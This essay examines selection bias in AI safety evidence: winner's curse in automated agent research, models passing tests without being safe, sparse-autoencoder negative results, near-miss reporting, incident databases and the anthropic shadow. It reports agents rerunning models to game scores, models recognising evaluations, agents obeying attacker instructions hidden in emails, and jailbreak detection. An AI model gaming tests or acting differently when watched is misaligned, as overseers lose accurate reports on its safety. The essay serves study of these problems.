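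Retesting a method on new questions from the same benchmark corrects for luck, but not for a benchmark that measures too little. In one experiment, a team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. New questions from the first benchmark would probably have confirmed the 71%, and the researchers found the problem only when they used different benchmarks.

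Held-out tests also miss side effects that nobody measures. The agents' methods had to preserve each model's general abilities, but the check would miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

The comparison with human researchers favours the agents for a similar reason. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents could try about 150 methods per problem and learn from the results, while people submitted about four ideas per problem and could not revise them. Luck alone would inflate the best score out of 150 by about 2.6 standard errors, and the best out of four by about 1.0. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat the human and agent results as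 a direct comparison.

Some agents exploited the winner's curse on purpose. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the reruns reached the top three.

In a later experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agents were trying to raise the score on Petri itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check, and the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

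Unlike most human research, this project produced a record of every method the agents tested. When the researchers removed the forum where the agents read about one another's successes and failures, the best sycophancy score fell from 23% to 17%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Correcting for bias in model design

Researchers have also used PET-PEESE, a standard correction for publication bias, to study language models' performance rather than their safety. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 publicly available models to find which design choices go with better results. After the correction, the design choices with the largest effects raised accuracy by only about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. This agreed with the team's earlier conclusion that such choices matter less than a model's size and training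 data.

The correction probably had little bias to remove. PET-PEESE checks for signs that unfavourable noisy results are missing, but Liu and colleagues had the models' results on a common set of benchmarks, whether good or bad. The more serious gap is the designs that developers tried and abandoned. Liu and colleagues say they cannot observe these, and no calculation on the surviving models could recover them.

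Liu and colleagues ran a better check by training new models on a small scale to test their conclusions about training data. The results mostly agreed with those conclusions. For example, they supported the finding that a corpus with 15–25% code gives a good balance between programming and language skills.

### Models that pass without being safe

Selection continues after researchers choose an intervention, because a company tests the resulting models before releasing them. Suppose 100 models fail a safety test. An intervention repairs 30 of them and leads 10 more to pass without making them safer. If the company releases the 40 that pass, a quarter of them are unsafe.

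A model can pass a safety test without being safe if it learns to behave well only in situations like those tested. It may even learn to recognise when someone is testing it. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied their approach to larger models, they rejected any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated.

The number of models that pass can also be a poor guide to which intervention is best. Here are three interventions, each applied to 100 failing models:

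| Intervention | Repaired | Pass without repair | Total that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| C | 25 | 2 | 27 | 7% |

Interventions A and B look equally good to anyone who counts passes, although A repairs three times as many models. C looks worst, but models that pass after it are the most likely to be safe.

Repeating the intervention increases the number of unsafe models that pass. If the company keeps applying intervention A to the models that still fail, and it works equally well each time, all 100 will eventually pass. A quarter of the passing models will still be unsafe, but that will be 25 models instead of 10.

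A second test can help if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. If it catches 8 of the 10 unsafe models that passed after intervention A, and fails none of the safe ones, only 2 of the 32 models that still pass are unsafe. A second test with the same weaknesses as the first would catch none of the 10.

Outside researchers mostly study released models, so they cannot easily tell whether an intervention made models safer or only helped the company choose the ones that passed its tests. Access to the same model before and after an intervention would help. One example of a "before" model is the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training.

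### Negative results that changed priorities

Safety researchers sometimes publish failures, and other researchers act on them. The clearest case concerns sparse autoencoders, which are used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number can contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match a concept people recognise.

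In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helps with a practical task, detecting when a user wants something harmful. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with tricks called jailbreaks, then tested them on different requests and new jailbreaks. A linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the original numbers, was almost perfect. A detector that used one dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on more relevant data closed only about half of the gap.

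The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its members wrote that their own results alone would not have changed their minds, but other groups had also found that sparse autoencoders did poorly. If those groups had not shared their negative results, the team might have carried on.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting poor-quality data. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and in the informal post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled that promising results had repeatedly misled them at first, but the advantage disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline. A team that stopped at the first promising result would have published a paper saying that sparse autoencoders worked better.

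Kantamneni and colleagues also noted "surprisingly few negative results" about whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. This is perhaps the closest thing to direct evidence that AI safety researchers leave negative results unreported, but it is weak. Few people may have run such tests, or some may have reported their failures outside academic papers. Smith and colleagues did this because they did not think their findings suited a paper, so anyone who counted only papers would have wrongly treated their study as unreported.

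More negative results followed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features. In the conference version, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced the data fairly well.

A run of failures can also lead people to reject a method too broadly. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already had in mind, such as harmful intent. They argue that sparse autoencoders are still especially useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues also continued to recommend them for exploring strange behaviour in models.

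The DeepMind team later changed its approach to interpretability more broadly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda described a shift towards tasks that address safety problems in today's models and have measurable results. The earlier test on harmful requests was a task of this kind.

These cases show that researchers can publish failures, but not that they often do, because we only know about the failures that reached the public. A negative result about a famous method attracts readers, and well-known teams risk little by admitting they were wrong. A student who finds that an obscure method does nothing has much less reason to write it up.

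### Getting failures into the record

Preregistration could make it harder to hide a failed intervention or report only the best of many versions. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that AI conferences and journals do not generally require it. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the conference itself. Researchers in other fields say preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though they recommend it overall.

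AI researchers could preregister only the final test of the method they select and leave the search for it unplanned. This would suit researchers who work by quick trial and error and cannot describe in advance methods they have not yet thought of. They could also report how many versions they tried, which takes almost no effort and lets readers estimate the winner's curse, the amount by which picking the best result overstates how well the method works.

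Software agents can register every attempt. Anthropic's automated researchers had to write a short paper about each method before they saw its score, and they could not change the paper afterwards. This stopped them from inventing a new rationale to fit the result, but anyone could still pick the highest score, so the winning methods needed a separate test.

Researchers also need places to publish null results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend more funding for workshops that welcome them, and mention one at NeurIPS that ran a competition to debunk common beliefs about deep learning. A new journal for alignment research could help by accepting papers before the results are known, as Registered Reports do. If its editors preferred methods that worked, the journal would instead become another filter against null results. Most of the missing null results in TESS were never written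 up, so no journal could have published them. A one-page form for the method, the model, the number of attempts and the result might lead researchers to report more of them.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release, but what the public learns depends on their agreements with the companies. If a company can remove passages from a report, readers may not learn which interventions failed. Delaying a report on a model's weaknesses can matter as much as blocking it if millions of people start using the model before the report appears.

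Evaluators could make the gaps easier to judge by publishing a list of the tests they ran and stating where a company removed something. Navaie would also require every report on an attempt to break a model's safeguards to include a public summary, the limits placed on the attackers and the standard for success, even if other details stay confidential.

Companies also have a reason to wait for their rivals to publish failed interventions first, because a company that publishes its failures may look less safe than a rival that has failed more often but published none of them. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences and funders set the rules for everyone. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and a lottery could decide which claims independent teams check, so that nobody can submit only their strongest work.

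### When to withhold a result

Some failures are dangerous to publish in full. If a company finds that a certain kind of request gets past its safeguards, a detailed report would show attackers what to type, and the company may need months to fix the problem. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test less useful. Companies may also legitimately protect their trade secrets.

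Most null results carry no such risk. A report that a training method failed to reduce sycophancy does not help anyone build a weapon. It is usually safe to disclose that a study took place, even when its details are dangerous. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and records of side effects.

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with dangerous details removed, access for approved researchers only, and delayed release. A committee that includes someone from outside the project would choose the level. It would have to explain who could misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log would list each restriction, the kind of material it covers and who approved it. Anyone could challenge the decision.

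Without such a log, a researcher could call any embarrassing result too dangerous to publish. A log would count a failed safeguard among the attempts without revealing why it failed, so other researchers could estimate how often that type of safeguard works. Approved researchers could ask to see the details before spending a year repeating the experiment.

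## Near misses and incident records

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People usually notice when a safeguard fails and causes harm, but they often don't record near misses, because there is no damage to explain. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers issues a command to delete the customer database, and the command fails only because the agent's password expired that morning. The engineers might investigate for a week, or they might renew the password and carry on.

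### What a near miss is evidence of

A near miss shows both that danger came close and that something stopped it. Whether it should alarm or reassure people depends on what they were unsure about beforehand.

Suppose the engineers know that a dangerous command does damage half the time, purely by chance, but don't know how often the agent issues one. They think once in 1,000 days and once in 50 days are equally likely. Then one day the agent issues a dangerous command that does no damage. This near miss is 20 times as likely at the higher rate, so the odds of the higher rate go from even to 20 to 1. The engineers' estimate of the chance of damage on a given day rises from about 0.5% to about 1%.

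Now suppose they know that the agent regularly issues dangerous commands, but not how well the company's permission system blocks them. They think it equally likely that the system lets through 1% of these commands or 50%. The better system is about twice as likely to block a given command, so in this case the near miss is mildly good news. It lowers their estimate of the chance that the next dangerous command does damage from about 26% to 17%.

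The expired password gives no such reassurance, because the permission system was never tested. To learn from a near miss, people first need to find out what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again.

Near misses matter most to organisations that have had few accidents or none. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews two ways for such organisations to learn. One is to experience a rare event more richly, for example by collecting dozens of facts about a single crash. The other is to simulate experience, and near misses are useful for this because a small change in the story turns each of them into an accident. The paper also discusses the tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. Everyone at a company could wrongly agree that the failed deletion shows how good its security is.

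### Near misses that people judge as successes

Experiments suggest that people tend to find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. According to a later account by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen in *Harvard Business Review*, the manager was short of time and had not investigated a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because it happened to be aligned with the sun.

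Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, even though those in the near-miss group had learned that the flaw was real. Ratings after a failure were significantly different. Because the manager's decisions were the same each time, this difference is outcome bias.

In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice could have been sensible if people had lowered that estimate, since surviving a danger can be evidence that the protection works.

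These were decisions about imaginary projects, but pilots have made a similar mistake. Georgetown University describes an accident in which the crew of a Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to a relatively short runway. The approach had worked before, so anyone looking only at earlier results would have seen a series of successful landings.

According to an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, argues that almost no one else routinely treats near misses as warnings before something bad happens.

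### What a clean record can show

Suppose an AI system performs the same risky task n times without an accident. If each trial is independent and has a chance p of an accident, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the accident rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. This means that if the accident rate were above 1%, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance it is lower.

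If people report only a share r of accidents, each trial has a chance p × r of producing a reported accident, and the bound becomes 3/(n × r). If people report a third of accidents, 300 trials without a report are compatible with an accident rate of up to 3%.

| Trials without a reported accident | Bound if people report every accident | Bound if they report one in three | Bound if they report one in fifty |
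|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Unlike with unlisted companies and experiments, the number of trials here is known, so an unreported accident counts as a success. The upper bound on the accident rate therefore depends on r, the probability that an accident is reported. If r could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, 300 trials with no reported accidents give an upper bound between 1% and 10%. If r is zero, as with a disaster that leaves nobody to report it, a clean record gives no bound.

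The formula also works only if the trials resemble one another and the situations where the system will later be used. Running the same prompt a thousand times reveals little about other prompts, and a record from last year's model may not apply to this year's.

Counting near misses does not by itself improve the bound. Suppose that in 3,000 trials, 12 dangerous commands get past the first safeguard and the last safeguard blocks all 12. Dangerous commands reach the last safeguard in 0.4% of trials, and with no failures in 12 attempts, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/12, or 25%. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, the same as the bound from 3,000 clean trials.

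Near misses are more useful if engineers use them to decide which safeguard to test. If the engineers stage 300 dangerous commands and the last safeguard blocks them all, its failure rate is probably below 1%. The bound on the accident rate then falls to roughly 0.4% × 1% = 0.004%, which is 25 times lower than before the test. This calculation holds only if the staged commands are as hard to block as the real ones.

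### How aviation collects near misses

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), founded in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. The FAA had started a similar programme in 1975 but then decided, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), that it would work better if an independent body with no power to punish anyone handled the reports.

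People have good reasons not to report their own mistakes, and the system's rules remove or weaken several of those reasons. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that NASA removes the names of people and airlines from the reports. A pilot who reports a possible violation within ten days also gets limited immunity. The FAA can still take action, but it cannot suspend the pilot's certificate, so the pilot can keep flying. The system does not accept reports of accidents or deliberate violations.

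The FAA also had its own system for reporting near collisions, and it could act against pilots based on what they reported there, so a pilot with something to hide was better off reporting to NASA. Tamuz found that some reports were terse and seemed intended only to protect the pilot, while others described dangers in which the pilot had broken no rule. This suggests the incentive isn't the only reason people report.

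NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, puts the number of reports at more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total. The analysts who read them are mostly retired pilots and controllers. They look for urgent hazards and for patterns, and after a crash they search for near accidents under similar conditions. They sometimes call people for more details but do not investigate independently. *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports.

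The reports have revealed dangers that few people would have looked for. Some showed that drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a deadly distraction, which led to rules against cockpit distractions. Others described skilled pilots who almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even at the prescribed following distance. But that information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which did nothing until after several accidents.

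Definitions can also keep near misses out of the records. Tamuz describes one over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. When two aircraft came too close, the FAA classified the event as either a controller's error or a pilot's deviation, depending on who was responsible. It kept the two in separate databases, which made common causes harder to find.

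### Why counts of reports are not rates

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an airline has 200 near misses in a year and its pilots report 10% of them, giving 20 reports. The next year it makes flying safer and encourages reporting, so near misses fall to 100 and pilots report 30% of them. The number of reports rises to 30, even though there were half as many near misses.

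The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends because willingness to report differs between groups and some people have never heard of the system. The details in the reports can also be wrong. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

Automatic monitoring gives more reliable counts. As early as 1986, FAA computers detected when aircraft in controlled airspace came closer together than the rules allowed. But such systems detect only what their designers programmed them to detect, and their data often don't show why something went wrong. Tamuz therefore recommends using several systems with different weaknesses.

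AI companies could do this more easily than airlines could in 1986, because they can log everything an agent does. The monitor that caught some of Anthropic's automated researchers cheating checked a known number of cases, so its results were close to a rate. It could still have missed kinds of cheating that nobody had thought of, and an employee who noticed something odd might have caught those.

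The aviation system's anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide an airline's name because many airlines fly similar planes. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a report that described a model in useful detail could identify its maker. A reporting body might have to keep such details confidential and publish only what several companies' reports had in common.

### What AI incident databases contain

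The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, follows aviation's example. Its founder argued that companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no shared record of failures. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also argue for collecting reports, because many risks depend on how people use a model and may appear only after it has been tested and released.

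Reports of near misses in aviation come mostly from the people involved, while public AI incident databases depend much more on journalists and other outsiders. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users reported too little.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this information appears in companies' reports to investors. US law requires publicly traded companies to describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. For 1,901 of them, the company that provided or used the AI system had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident.

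They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and checked whether the company's filings mentioned the relevant type.

| | Earlier filings mentioned the risk | Earlier filings did not |
|---|---|---|
| Next filing mentioned the risk | 845 | 99 |
| Next filing did not | 7 | 950 |

In half of the cases, the company did not mention the risk before or after the incident. The other half is weaker evidence of disclosure than it looks, because a general warning counted as a mention. The researchers checked a sample of 94 incidents whose risks the companies had mentioned both before and after, and confirmed that the warning fitted the harm in 89. Almost half of those warnings were general statements about the company's AI as a whole. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

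Someone who relied on companies' reports to investors would therefore learn of at most about one in fifty known incidents, as in the last column of the table of clean records. They would probably learn of an even smaller share of all incidents, since some never reach any database.

The omissions also varied by type of risk. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

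Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to who is harmed. A system failure hurts the company, and victims of discrimination or privacy violations can sometimes sue. When a harm is spread across society, no single victim can easily hold the company to account.

The figures depend on how the researchers matched incidents to warnings. They used language models for most of the sorting, though the results closely matched those of human checkers. When they sorted risks into seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the share of incidents that companies never mentioned fell from 50% to 42%. It was still 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm. The comparison also leaves out about 7,100 incidents that could not be matched with filings on both sides, so it provides little evidence about companies that do not file with the SEC.

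Companies can disclose more risks without giving investors more useful information. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Something similar happened earlier with computer security. Companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn investors regardless of their own exposure. Disclosure worked better in US mining, where injuries fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those filings contained each mine's own record, which is harder to copy from a competitor than a general warning.

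### Whether companies must report near misses

Near misses are even less likely to appear in these databases than harms. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,129 came from an OECD monitor that groups news stories about AI. Allmendinger and colleagues were studying harm, so they kept only the monitor's cases in which harm had occurred. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as well as harms, but somebody has to make them public first.

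Most legal reporting duties are also triggered by harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agent's deletion command had failed at a power company, the event would not count as a serious incident under the Act.

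California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count before anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The law therefore covers one important kind of near miss but leaves out many others, such as an agent making a dangerous mistake without deceiving anyone.

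SEC filings have no category for near misses. A company must disclose a near miss only if it would matter to investors, and an event that cost nothing may not seem important to them. The SEC has declined to adopt rules specific to AI. In research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies rarely mentioned specific AI incidents in the filings that followed.

Several organisations want a public body to collect the missing reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database to which companies could report incidents and emerging threats. The Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have also supported the idea.

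The designers of any database would have to avoid the problem of the FAA's two categories. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, covers only incidents involving safety and rights and leaves out attacks on AI systems by outsiders. That makes the subject manageable, but when an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, the incident is both an attack and a mistake by the agent. If one database records attacks and another records mistakes, neither may contain enough of these cases to show the pattern.

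### When failures get too much attention

Incident databases can also make AI look more dangerous than it is, because they contain no successes. A thousand recorded chatbot failures might come from a million conversations or from a trillion. Recorded incidents could rise every year even as conversations became safer, because more people used chatbots.

Comparisons between products have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users has 50 recorded incidents and one with a million users has 5. The popular chatbot has ten times as many recorded incidents but a tenth as many per user. If journalists write about half of the popular chatbot's failures and only a tenth of the other's, the true numbers are 100 and 50. The less popular chatbot then has 50 times as many failures per user, even though it has fewer recorded incidents.

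Journalists also prefer some kinds of failure to others. A chatbot that tells a student to die is an obvious story. A program that wrongly lowers thousands of people's credit scores by a few points may never become one, because none of them can see what happened to the others. News coverage can therefore exaggerate how common dramatic failures are relative to dull ones, while still missing most failures of both kinds. Scaling up all the reported counts to correct for underreporting would leave dramatic failures overrepresented.

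Readers also cannot tell how well safeguards work from a record that contains only harms. If safeguards stop 1,980 dangerous events and fail to stop 20, the record will show the 20 failures but not the 99% success rate. Wald's data had the opposite gap, because it covered only the planes that came back. Similarly, a reader who saw only the near misses would think the safeguards never fail.

### Estimating how much goes unreported

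If two databases collect incidents independently, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many incidents are in neither. Suppose one contains 300 incidents and the other 200, with 60 in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there were 200/0.2 = 1,000 in total, of which 560 are in neither database. For AI incidents, this estimate would probably be too low, because databases that rely on the same newspapers tend to contain the same cases, which increases the overlap. It also excludes events that had no chance of being recorded, including most near misses inside companies, a limitation shared by the method for estimating lost manuscripts.

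An outside evaluator with access to a company could measure r more directly by staging harmless events that look like near misses and counting how many the staff report. If they report 20 of 60, r is about one third. The staged events would have to be as hard to notice as real ones, and staff who knew about the exercise might report more than usual. People may also be more willing to report a stranger's mistake than their own, so the evaluator should include events that seem to be the reporter's fault.

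## The anthropic shadow and catastrophes that no one would survive to record

Scientists judge the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes partly from traces in Earth's rocks, but they could never find traces of a disaster that ended all life, because nobody would be left to look. Researchers call such disasters the anthropic shadow and disagree about whether the shadow makes the world look safer than it is.

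### Why survivors might underestimate the danger

The astronomer Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, made the argument in a debate about alien life. Some scientists held that complex life is rare because Earth had just the right number of catastrophes, enough to make room for new species but too few to end life. Ćirković replied that observers would find a survivable history behind them however dangerous most planets are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the same reasoning to human extinction. It runs as follows:

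1. Scientists estimate how often natural disasters happen partly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash.
2. People can study those traces only because an unbroken line of ancestors survived.
3. A severe enough disaster would have broken that line. A recent one could do so more easily than an ancient one, because life would have had less time to recover.
4. The disasters in the record are therefore not a fair sample. The worst recent ones cannot be in it.
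5. Estimates based on the record are therefore too low, especially for the deadliest disasters.

Critics mostly accept everything here except the conclusion.

Both papers illustrate the bias with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Suppose both are 10%, and imagine 10,000 planets like Earth. Nothing happens on 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 have a catastrophe, and people survive on 100. That leaves 9,100 planets with people who can study the past, of whom only 100 in 9,100, or 1.1%, find a catastrophe. The true chance was 9.1 times as high. In general:

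chance that survivors find a catastrophe = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

overconfidence factor = P / (that chance) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

PQ is the share of planets with both a catastrophe and survivors, and 1 − P is the share with no catastrophe. In the table, P stays at 10% and Q varies.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe | Survivors who find one in their past | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 90 |
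| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 9.9% | 1.01 |

The factor can never exceed 1/Q, so the shadow fades quickly as survival becomes more likely. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues expected the bias to matter most where scientists rely on Earth's own record. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids with telescopes and count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed our ancestors. Supervolcanoes have no such outside check. The researchers also plotted known craters by size and age and found no large recent ones, which may illustrate the shadow. This is weak evidence, because very large impacts are so rare that a short recent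 period would probably contain none anyway.

The most extreme case Ćirković and colleagues considered was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined whether a particle accelerator could trigger it. They doubted it could, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years and Earth was still here. Ćirković and colleagues objected that anyone able to ask the question would find Earth still here, however likely such a disaster was. They accepted another part of the argument, that accelerators cause far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does.

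### Estimating the risk despite the shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the date of Earth's formation as evidence that survivorship bias would not distort. If something often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was sterilised. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is evidence that such catastrophes are rare.

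Suppose habitable planets formed in two equal batches, 5 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and life took equally long to produce observers in both. If a region of space lasts 1 billion years on average, the later planets are only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, as likely to produce observers as the earlier ones, so hardly any observers would live on later planets. If a region lasts 10 billion years on average, about 40% of observers would live on later planets.

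Using a realistic model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom found that sterilising events are on average more than 2.5 billion years apart (95% confidence), or more than 1.1 billion years apart at 99.9% confidence. An earlier safety report had estimated that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Combining the two puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The limit does not apply to disasters that depend on human technology, such as nuclear war, or to natural ones that would leave the planet habitable.

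Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of human history instead. If the annual extinction rate is μ, humanity's chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending it each year, its chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would have been one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. This is the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for a clean safety record, with years as the trials.

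Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether the shadow could undermine these limits. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science, so anyone able to study fossils must have a long history. The researchers modelled this in several ways. If the ability arises by chance in a single step, the bias raises the strictest limit by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the looser ones by a factor of less than 2. The bias is small because, if extinction usually came within a thousand years, the few species to develop science would be those that did so very quickly. Their scientists would find a short history, not one of 200,000 years.

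The bias can be severe only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme case, science takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, so every scientist finds a history at least that long and cannot infer the danger from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible. Art and advanced tools were widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa had them as early as 164,000 years ago, so development did not follow a fixed timetable.

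They also checked their limits against other species, whose extinction would not have stopped humans from studying them. Related human species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million. These lifespans are consistent with an annual extinction risk well below 1 in 87,000.

### Thomas's case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow should make essentially no difference to these estimates. Thomas agrees that survivors tend to find fewer disasters than the true rate would predict. But a long history of survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel.

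To see the cancellation, suppose Earth has gone through 11 periods and had one supervolcanic eruption, which life survived. Each eruption has a 10% chance of sparing life. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 under one hypothesis and 1 in 11 under the other. These figures match Ćirković and colleagues' example, where P is a half and survivors find a frequency of 1 in 11.

| What happened | Probability if P is 1/2 | Probability if P is 1/11 | Evidence |
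|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

Anyone who looks only at the middle row will think the true rate is probably much higher than the recorded one. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, because it leaves out how unlikely survival was at the higher rate. The combined evidence strongly favours 1 in 11, the recorded frequency. We would also get 72 to 1 if eruptions were harmless, because the probability of both events is 11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q, and Q is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels.

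Thomas compares this to someone who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is fair, while a dog that sometimes barks at heads stays quiet. The dog's silence is evidence that there were few heads, but once the person has counted the heads, the silence adds no evidence about the coin.

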